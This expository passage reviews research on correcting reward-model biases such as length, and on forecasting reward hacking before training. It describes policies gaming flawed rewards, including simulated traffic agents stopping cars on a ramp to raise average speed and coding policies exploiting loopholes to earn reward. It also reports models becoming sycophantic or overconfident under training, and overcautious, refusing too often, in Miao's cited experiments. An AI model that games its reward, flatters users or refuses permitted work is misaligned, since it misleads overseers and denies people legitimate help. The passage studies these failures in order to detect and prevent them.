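Lamparth and colleagues call the harmful version of this effect "reward bias substitution" and looked for it in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the response, with the 0-point runs as the control. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

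They then tested the policies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and TriviaQA, where the policy writes its own answer and states how likely that answer is to be right.

| | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
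| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the larger penalty, the policy became more confident while getting many more answers wrong. Training without a penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty must have caused both changes. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a right answer, did not change significantly.

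The likely explanation is that the penalty discouraged hedging, and the reward model also gives hedged answers lower scores. Fein and colleagues had tested this reward model and four others by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five scored a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6%.

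But this explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Sounding more confident does not make an answer wrong, and accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4. The penalty may have damaged accuracy more directly. In this experiment, Lamparth and colleagues did not measure how strongly the reward model favoured stated confidence, or whether the policy refused more questions. Accuracy also varied widely across the four runs with the larger penalty (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.52).

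The larger penalty removed a contaminant but also added a pressure toward shorter responses that the original reward did not have. Unpenalized training had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, while the penalty of 8 made them 22 tokens shorter than the base policy's. The penalty of 4 returned responses to roughly their original length, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that a strong length penalty can damage other traits, but weaker evidence that cancelling an existing length bias does so.

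Pressure may also move to different traits in different models. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and colleagues in which three other language models trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training. The models became overcautious and refused too often. Miao and colleagues showed this through examples and did not compare refusal rates with those of models trained without the penalty.

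### Five outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify the effect of a correction by comparing two ideal policies with the same β, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether the target improved and whether the average of any contaminant other than the one the correction was aimed at changed.

| Outcome | Target | Other contaminants |
|---|---|---|
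| Success | Improves | No change |
| Success with a side effect | Improves | At least one changes |
| Substitution | Stays the same or gets worse | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Gets worse | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

Substitution includes decreases in other contaminants as well as increases. A length correction that also reduced flattery but left the target unchanged would count as substitution, even though one bias had not replaced another, so the direction of the change matters as much as the label.

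The outcome can also depend on which responses the developer used to fit the correction. In one constructed example, the reward contains both length and its square. This reward falls with length among very short responses but rises with length among responses of average length, so corrections fitted to the two sets have opposite signs. One correction improves the target and the other lowers it.

### What a fixed audit can't show

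Developers usually check a correction on an audit distribution to see whether the reward still depends on length and still ranks good responses above bad ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can always distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the audit.

The proof uses the arithmetic of the example above. The reward is s + k + q, where s is length, k is another contaminant and q is true quality, and the correction deletes s. In the audit distribution, all three are independent. The proof then considers four base policies that differ only in how length correlates with the other two traits. With b = 1, deleting length changes each of the others by minus its correlation with length:

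| Correlation of length with k | Correlation of length with q | Change in k | Change in q | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit responses, the rewards and the correction are identical in all four cases, so every audit score is identical too. (In the row for substitution the other contaminant actually falls. Reversing the sign of its correlation with length would make it rise, and the proof would work just as well.)

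The theorem assumes that the audit responses don't come from the base policy and that training reaches the ideal KL-penalized solution. It shows only that audits can mislead, not that they usually do. The result does not apply if the audit responses come from the base policy and the developer knows β. The developer can then weight each response by e^(reward/β), once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, to estimate the result of training on each without doing the training. The estimates become unreliable when training favours responses that the base policy rarely produces.

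The first assumption is realistic for public benchmarks such as RewardBench, which score a reward model on the same responses whatever policy a developer plans to train. Such a benchmark can't reveal an outcome that depends on the base policy, even if it adds more questions or traits.

Benchmarks that only count correct rankings also don't detect changes in the spread of the rewards, which affect training like a change in β. Deleting a trait usually changes the spread, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation of the rewards before and after a correction.

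### What evidence is enough

The matching theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome by also measuring the target and every other contaminant in responses from the two trained policies. The developer then looks up the outcome in the table of definitions.

This is true almost by definition, since the outcomes are defined by those measurements. The theorem's assumptions are also demanding, because the developer must measure true quality, have a list of which traits are contaminants, and know the averages exactly. With a finite sample, the developer has to decide how small a difference counts as no change. A contaminant missing from the list can grow unnoticed, so the developer can certify at most that no listed trait took over.

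Lamparth and colleagues' practical advice is still useful. They recommend testing a corrected reward with best-of-N or a short training run, on at least two base policies from different model families, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality.

A survey of 30 published works on correcting reward bias found that none reported enough to establish that its correction had succeeded. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only in the survey's own re-test. Another twelve showed that trained policies improved but did not track a stated list of other contaminants. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of a trained policy's responses. None of the 30 measured the confidence of those responses, which length penalties are likely to affect. These gaps in the evidence do not show that the corrections failed.

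### Two published corrections

The two works that Lamparth and colleagues re-tested correct a finished reward model without retraining it. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) treat the reward as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They fit a smooth curve to many scored responses to predict reward from length, giving the most weight at each length to responses of similar length. They subtract the curve's prediction from each response's reward. Correcting 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

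The method assumes that longer responses are on average no better than shorter ones, so like other length corrections it can remove some of the reward for real quality. Combined with a fixed length penalty, it still raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points, and the worst loss was about one point.

Fein and colleagues correct for length bias by changing the reward model's internal activations. They average the activations for long correct solutions and for short correct solutions to the same mathematics problems, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the activations that tracks length. Before the model computes a reward, they remove the part of the response's activations that lies along this direction. They don't need to know whether the bias favours long or short answers, so the method can also correct the newer models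 that penalize length. It lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

### The re-test

Lamparth and colleagues applied both corrections to the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 responses and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On AlpacaEval, the win rate is how often the corrected model's picks beat the uncorrected model's, adjusted for length.

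| Reward model | Win rate with curve removed | Win rate with direction removed | GSM8K accuracy, uncorrected | With curve removed | With direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
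| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

The curve did very well on the usual audit on AlpacaEval, cutting the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts together from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and among those responses the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. It also rose on GSM8K, from 0.076 to 0.096.

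The curve can fail in this way because it mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose some prompts call for long answers and also tend to get high rewards, but length doesn't affect the reward among answers to any one prompt. The curve will slope upward, and subtracting it will penalize the longer answers to every prompt. The correction can therefore remove a bias from the audit while adding one to the comparisons that training uses.

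On AlpacaEval, removing the direction reduced the correlation within prompts for all five models, to an average of about 0.04. It raised the win rate for four of them but lowered it for the AllenAI model. Removal's average gain on GSM8K came entirely from DeBERTa, the oldest model and the one with the strongest bias toward length.

The comparison isn't fully independent, because Lamparth and Fein helped develop the method that did better. They also used the curve at its default strength, although Huang and colleagues got their best RewardBench results at about 1.4 times that strength. Most of the differences are small. The re-test also didn't measure confidence or any contaminant besides length, so it can't show whether the losses came from substitution or overcorrection.

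### How a correction creates a deficiency

A correction can overshoot because it is too strong or because it removes something useful. Lamparth and colleagues suggest telling these causes apart by applying only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction improves the target over no correction, the full correction was too strong. If no fraction does, they conclude that the correction removed useful information.

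The earlier example of length and detail shows what such a loss can look like. The target was accuracy plus detail, the reward was accuracy plus 0.6 times length, and length had a correlation of 0.6 with detail. If a developer removes a fraction f of the weight on length, a pressure of b raises the target by

b × (1 + 0.36 × (1 − f))

Length is a contaminant here, but it was also standing in for detail, which the reward model doesn't measure. Removing any fraction of the weight on length therefore makes the reward model worse, because nothing else compensates for that deficiency. The proposed test would detect the loss, but the developer couldn't tell from it whether to restore the weight on length or start measuring detail. The loss is much smaller if the policy has learned to pad its responses.

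In practice, corrections have also removed useful information. Bu and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, tested two ways of removing length bias from reward models. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had preferred the longer answer.

Fein and colleagues found a similar problem with confidence. They attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether the reward models favoured higher confidence on questions the models could answer correctly. They then removed the directions associated with stated confidence, at half or full strength. The table gives the correlation between the confidence level a model preferred and whether it answered correctly.

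| Reward model | Uncorrected | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Full removal mostly took away an unjustified preference for confidence in the Qwen model. In the two Llama models, it also took away much of the link between confidence and correctness, which a good reward should keep. The same trait can therefore be mostly a contaminant in one reward model and partly a useful signal in another.

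Agreement with the user was even harder to separate from correctness. Fein and colleagues could not make the reward models resist users' wrong suggestions without making them less likely to accept correct ones or causing some other loss. Agreement and correctness seem to overlap too much in the activations for a single direction to separate them.

### Does cutting length encourage agreement?

Length may be related to sycophancy as well as to confidence. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. An AI judge had labelled whether each response endorsed the poster's behaviour. After adjustment for the model and the post, endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% confidence interval 108.9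 to 140.0).

Explaining to people why they were wrong may take more words than reassuring them. If so, a length penalty could make endorsement more common even if nothing in the reward favours it. But when the models were asked separately for a simple verdict, siding with the author was not reliably associated with response length. The two measures of sycophancy agreed on only 72% of responses.

By contrast, Lamparth and colleagues cite Beigi and colleagues, who found that policies trained to exploit verbosity also became more sycophantic, and vice versa. In that setting, reducing verbosity might reduce sycophancy too. The penalized policies in the TriviaQA experiment did not become significantly more likely to abandon right answers, though that is a different behaviour from endorsing someone's conduct. The sign of the correlation between verbosity and sycophancy probably depends on the task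 and on what counts as sycophancy, so a developer would have to measure it for the policy in question.

### The case for single corrections

Developers still have reason to remove known contaminants. Removing one that is positively correlated with others weakens those too. If the contaminant is independent, removing it frees some of the KL divergence for real improvements. Policies trained on corrected rewards have also improved in practice.

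Huang and colleagues used original and corrected rewards to choose training examples for two language models. The correction raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval by about 9.5 points for the Llama model and 7 points for the Gemma model. A win rate may reflect a judge's tastes, but the researchers also tested the trained models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. In one setting, removing the contaminant helped preserve these abilities, though the correction had not directly targeted them. Training on the original rewards lowered the Gemma model's average score from 63.7 to 58.9, while training on the corrected rewards lowered it only to 60.8. A simple length penalty did nearly as well, at 60.5.

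Corrections for other traits have worked too. Removing the direction for hedging made all five of Fein and colleagues' reward models penalize expressions of doubt less. The models still scored a plain answer higher when they could identify the correct one, and scored a hedged answer higher when they couldn't. The agreement penalty that Papadatos and Freedman tested also reduced sycophancy, though that result is little evidence about overall quality.

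Correcting for one contaminant seems to help most when that contaminant is strong and carries little information about quality. Huang and colleagues found that their method changed strongly biased reward models the most and left nearly unbiased ones almost unchanged. DeBERTa's gain of 3.6 points on GSM8K in the re-test fits this pattern.

A list of contaminants is therefore a poor guide to what a developer should delete. Deleting one trait changes how training affects the others, and a trait near the top of the list may be the reward's only source of information about something valuable. When that is likely, as with length and detail, it is safer to measure the missing quality first than to delete the trait that stands in for it. If the quality can't be measured, a partial correction may keep some of the useful signal, as it did for confidence in the two Llama models.

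## Can amplification be forecast before training?

Full training runs are expensive, and an audit on fixed responses can't reliably predict their results, so developers would like to know before training which faults will grow. The simplest forecast would use only the type of fault. For example, if omissions always did harm and misweighting never did, a developer could judge a reward from its description. The closest thing to a test of this idea predates ChatGPT and involves no language models.

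### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulated environments. The agents controlled a few cars among simulated human drivers, adjusted social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, or gave insulin to a patient with diabetes. The researchers wrote down a true reward for each task, trained agents on nine flawed versions of these rewards, and tracked the true reward as they made the agents' neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

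They sorted the flaws into three types. Misweighting means the same as in the psychologists' list. A reward has the wrong *ontology* if it uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. It has the wrong *scope* if it covers too small a domain, such as speed on highways but not on local streets.

The fourth column below reclassifies the nine flaws using the psychologists' terms. Pan and colleagues did not use this classification, and some of the choices are debatable.

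| Task | Flaw in the reward | Original type | Psychologists' term | Did the true reward fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Ontology | Scale-unit bias | Yes | Yes |
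| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Deficiency | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes health costs too little | Misweighting | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political costs | Ontology | Deficiency | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Ontology | Contamination | No | No |
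| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of total cost | Ontology | Deficiency | Yes | No |

The clearest abrupt change came from rewarding speed. Small agents let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars already on the highway far outnumbered the stopped ones, but it also lengthened the average commute.

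This is a scale-unit problem because equal changes in speed do not produce equal changes in travel time. Suppose ten cars each drive a kilometre at 10 metres per second, which takes 100 seconds. If one car slows to 1 metre per second and the other nine speed up to 12, average speed rises from 10 to 10.9, but the average trip takes 175 seconds.

Whether the larger agents did worse in the glucose task depends on whether the patient wants the cheapest care or the safest. They lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger agents' treatment cost more overall.

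The contaminated reward in Riverraid did no harm. Larger agents fired less, as the reward encouraged, but they also flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints.

Neither way of sorting the flaws convincingly separates the harmful ones from the harmless ones. By the original types, the true reward fell for one of the four misweighted rewards and four of the other five. By the psychologists' terms, it fell for all three deficient rewards but not for the contaminated one. If the nine outcomes were shuffled at random, there would be a 12% chance that all three deficient rewards were harmful and a 17% chance that at most one of the misweighted rewards was. The sorting by the psychologists' terms was also done after the outcomes were known. Pan and colleagues also chose tasks that required balancing several goals, which is where an omission should do the most harm.

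A single flaw's effect could also depend on the kind of optimization pressure. In Riverraid, giving smooth movement too little weight did no harm as agents grew larger, but when the researchers trained an agent for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

Pan and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the flawed and true rewards in 30 runs of an agent that had completed less than 1% of its training. The correlation was somewhat more informative than the type of flaw. Rewards with very high correlations had harmless outcomes, and only the reward for speed had a negative correlation. But some rewards with clearly positive correlations also did harm. An early correlation can't reflect behavior that the agent learns only later, such as parking its cars on the ramp, and Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety.

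### A forecast from two numbers

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, ignore the type of fault and work from human ratings of existing responses. If d is the KL divergence from the base policy, their method, PACE, approximates the gain in the average human rating by

gain ≈ A√d + Bd

The first coefficient measures how well the reward and the ratings agree:

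A = √2 × Cov(J, r) / SD(r)

Here J is a response's human rating, r is its reward, and SD is the standard deviation. This is the same as √2 times the standard deviation of the ratings times their correlation with the reward, so A√d is the gain in the earlier example with normal distributions. The second coefficient corrects for curvature. If Z is the number of standard deviations by which a response's reward exceeds the average, then

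B = Cov(J, Z²) − ⅔ × Cov(J, Z) × E[Z³]

The first term is negative if responses with extreme rewards, high or low, tend to get poor ratings. The second term adjusts for skewed rewards. For example, if a few responses score far above the rest, the same KL moves the policy less far toward high rewards.

Suppose the base policy writes three equally common kinds of response, with rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and average ratings of 2, 4 and 3. The responses with reward 0 might be thorough answers, and those with reward 1 might be padded ones. The covariance between rating and reward is 0.33 and the standard deviation of the reward is 0.82, so A = 0.577. The rewards are symmetric, so the skewness term is zero and B = −0.5.

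| KL divergence | Forecast from A alone | Forecast from A and B | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.115 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 0.10 | 0.183 | 0.133 | 0.130 |
| 0.27 | 0.300 | 0.165 | 0.155 |
| 1.10 | 0.605 | 0.056 | 0 |

The true gain peaks at a KL of about 0.27. By a KL of 1.10, the policy writes only padded answers, whose rating of 3 equals the original average. The curvature term captures most of the slowdown here because the example is simple. Real rewards can change direction in ways that two coefficients can't represent.

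### How well the forecast did

Choi and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of human ratings, which cover summaries (SummEval), machine translations (WMT MQM) and short stories (OpenMEVA-MAGS). In these tests, one rater's scores served as the reward, and the average of the other raters' scores was the target. In a fourth test, GPT-4o's scores for the summaries were the reward. The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the items, forecast the gain on the other 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The table gives average errors at a KL of 0.10, in each dataset's own units.

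| | Summaries | Translations | Stories | Summaries scored by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual gain | 0.215 | 0.852 | 0.333 | 0.068 |
| Error using A and B | 0.017 | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Error using A alone | 0.031 | 0.130 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Error if the reward's mistakes are treated as unrelated to quality | 0.088 | 0.623 | 0.021 | 0.151 |

The full forecast missed by 4% to 17% of the actual gain. In the last row, treating the mistakes in GPT-4o's scores as noise gave an error more than twice as large as the gain, which is why a developer has to measure agreement between reward and ratings directly.

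Adding the curvature term improved the forecast on average, but it did so in only 56% to 67% of the splits. Fitting a rising curve from reward to rating worked about as well as using the two coefficients. The estimate of B is also sensitive to extreme rewards. When the researchers gave 1% of the stories extremely high rewards, the new estimates of B were almost unrelated to the original ones.

These tests reweighted existing items according to their rewards and calculated the new average rating, without training any model. The items used to estimate the coefficients could share prompts with the items used to test them, so the results don't show how well a forecast carries over to new prompts.

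The researchers made one comparison with real training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 968 preference pairs with DPO, which learns from preferences directly. One reward model chose the better and worse response in each pair, and a second stood in for human raters. At an average KL of 0.04, the ideal reweighting would have raised the second model's score by 0.042, and the forecast was 0.038. The trained policy raised it by 0.021, about half the ideal gain.

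Including B brought the forecast closer to the actual gain, but partly by accident. Both versions of the forecast were too low for the ideal reweighting, and the negative B moved the forecast toward the disappointing result of real training. The researchers also estimated the actual gain by reweighting 32 responses the original model had written to each prompt, so their estimate leaves out anything new the policy learned to write, such as a new kind of padding.

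### How weak is weak pressure?

Choi and colleagues checked their forecasts mainly up to a KL of 0.10. Even best-of-2 has a KL of about 0.19, and Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-N experiment, with N = 60,000, has a KL of about 10, roughly a hundred times the 0.10 limit. The forecast estimates whether gentle optimization should help and by how much. A negative B means the gain is starting to level off, but doesn't show that it will later turn into a loss.

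Forecasts from the base policy's responses can also miss rare errors. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad, and an AI judge scores bad responses one point above good ones. An expert who labels 300 random responses has a 74% chance of seeing no bad ones. Yet with b = 10 (a β of 0.1), the ideal policy would write bad responses 96% of the time.

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose a different way to choose which responses experts label. Their method, *envelope sampling*, draws responses from the policy that training on the current judge would produce, with extra weight on the less probable ones. After experts label these responses, the developer corrects the judge with these labels and trains the original policy on the corrected judge.

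In a simplified model where each label corrects only the response it belongs to, labelling the base policy's responses provably takes far more labels, roughly in inverse proportion to how common the bad responses are. In experiments on clinical notes and a controlled sycophancy task, correcting the judge reduced reward hacking with envelope samples but not with ordinary ones. The theory assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the experts, which a developer usually can't verify. The method also requires a policy optimized for the flawed judge, or a way to sample from one, so it takes more resources than an ordinary audit.

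### Forecasting from smaller training runs

A developer who can do some training can forecast what will happen under much stronger pressure. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied programming tasks with loopholes that let a policy earn reward without writing correct code. They wanted to predict the *onset* of hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the policy's attempts exploit a loophole.

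For each task, the simulator tracks the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, exploit the loophole or do something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of attempts and updates the probabilities using rules fitted to real training runs. Through these updates, success on one task can also change behaviour on others. The simulator needs the new policy's starting probabilities, but none of that policy's training data.

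The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and used it to forecast eight training setups for a 4-billion-parameter one. Its forecasts of the median onset of hacking were off by 11.3% on average. Running each setup five times and using the median gave an error of 23.5%, because onset varied so much between runs of the same setup. The simulator also ranked the setups well by how soon hacking took over, with a correlation of 0.85.

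How often a policy hacked before training did not determine how soon hacking became common. Some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach 50%, and the same policy could follow very different paths when the researchers changed the order of the tasks, the learning rate or the number of attempts per task. For instance, moving from easy tasks to hard ones made hacking worse. A forecast based only on the type of fault and its initial frequency would miss the effects of these training choices.

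The method needs a detector for the hack, and it forecasts only new setups on the same pool of tasks. A developer could not use it to learn about a loophole that never appeared in the smaller runs, or about a quality that nobody measured.

| Basis for the forecast | What the developer needs | What it can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Type of fault | A description of the target and the reward | Little on its own |
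| Covariance of each trait with the reward | Scored responses and a measure of each trait | Which traits start to rise or fall, and how fast |
| A and B | Scored responses with repeated human ratings | The gain in ratings under weak pressure |
| Simulated training | A detector for the fault and several smaller runs | When a known fault will take over |

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Another classification describes how optimization breaks a measure instead of what is wrong with the measure beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law:

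- In the *regressional* form, selecting for a high score also selects for luck or error, so the target improves less than the score.
- In the *extremal* form, the score tracks the target in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones, as when extra length helps only up to a point.
- In the *causal* form, an intervention raises the score without affecting whatever linked it to the target, as when a policy pads its answers.
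- In the *adversarial* form, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. The standard story, which may not be true, is that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Contamination and deficiency are both cases of an "ignored additional cause", in which an extra factor affects only the score (contamination) or only the goal (deficiency). Under selection, either can produce a regressional or an extremal failure, depending on how the extra factor is distributed. So knowing that a reward is contaminated isn't enough to predict how it will fail.

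Seeing the failure also doesn't reveal its cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, lists inflated length as a possible causal failure and a reward that rises faster than the target as a possible extremal failure. But it calls such matches "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because a diagnosis needs evidence of the mechanism as well as the symptom.

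When a policy's answers grow longer while experts' ratings fall, length alone doesn't show whether the failure is causal or extremal. If the new answers contain less detail than equally long answers from the base policy, the policy has probably learned to pad, which is a causal failure. The failure is more likely extremal if the new answers contain just as much detail but are longer than nearly anything the base policy wrote.

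### A procedure for developers

A developer who plans to train a medical assistant, for example, could combine these methods into a check that takes little compute and run it before full training. No published study appears to have tested the whole sequence.

1. *State the target.* The developer writes down what a good answer consists of, such as accurate advice, a clear statement of urgency and honesty about doubt. The developer also decides whether doctors or patients have the final say when they disagree.

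2. *List suspected faults.* Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends asking what a measure fails to capture and imagining in advance how people could game it. Here the developer might suspect that the reward favours length and ignores honesty about doubt. Editing answers before training, as in the rubric experiments, can check both suspicions. The list needs a measure of honesty even though the reward has none, and Manheim argues that even a rudimentary measure of a neglected outcome can be valuable.

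3. *Measure covariances.* The base policy writes, say, 32 answers to each of 200 prompts. The developer scores them and calculates how each trait varies with the reward among answers to the same prompt, since differences between prompts can mislead. Suppose the correlations are 0.2 for accuracy, 0.4 for length and −0.1 for honesty about doubt. With 6,400 answers, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond about 0.03 in either direction, so all three are probably real. By the covariance rule, weak pressure should raise accuracy and length and lower honesty. Choi and colleagues' formula works for any numerical trait, so the developer can also calculate A and B for each of these.

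4. *Apply mild selection.* The developer runs best-of-2 on new prompts. The better of two answers scores 0.56 standard deviations above average if rewards are normally distributed, so accuracy should rise by about 0.11 standard deviations, length should rise by 0.23 and honesty should fall by 0.06. Shapira and colleagues used a similar check to confirm the direction of sycophancy. A large miss suggests curvature, rare errors or a difference between the two sets of prompts. Selection can't reveal padding that a policy learns only in training, so a short training run should follow.

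5. *Measure again.* Experts rate a sample of the new answers, including some of the highest-scoring ones, and the developer recalculates the covariances. In the example with three kinds of response, the covariance between rating and reward falls from 0.33 at the start to 0.12 at a KL of 0.10, and reaches zero at the peak. A developer who sees such a fall should stop or repair the reward before applying more pressure. If the covariance holds up, the developer can increase the pressure slightly and repeat the last two steps.
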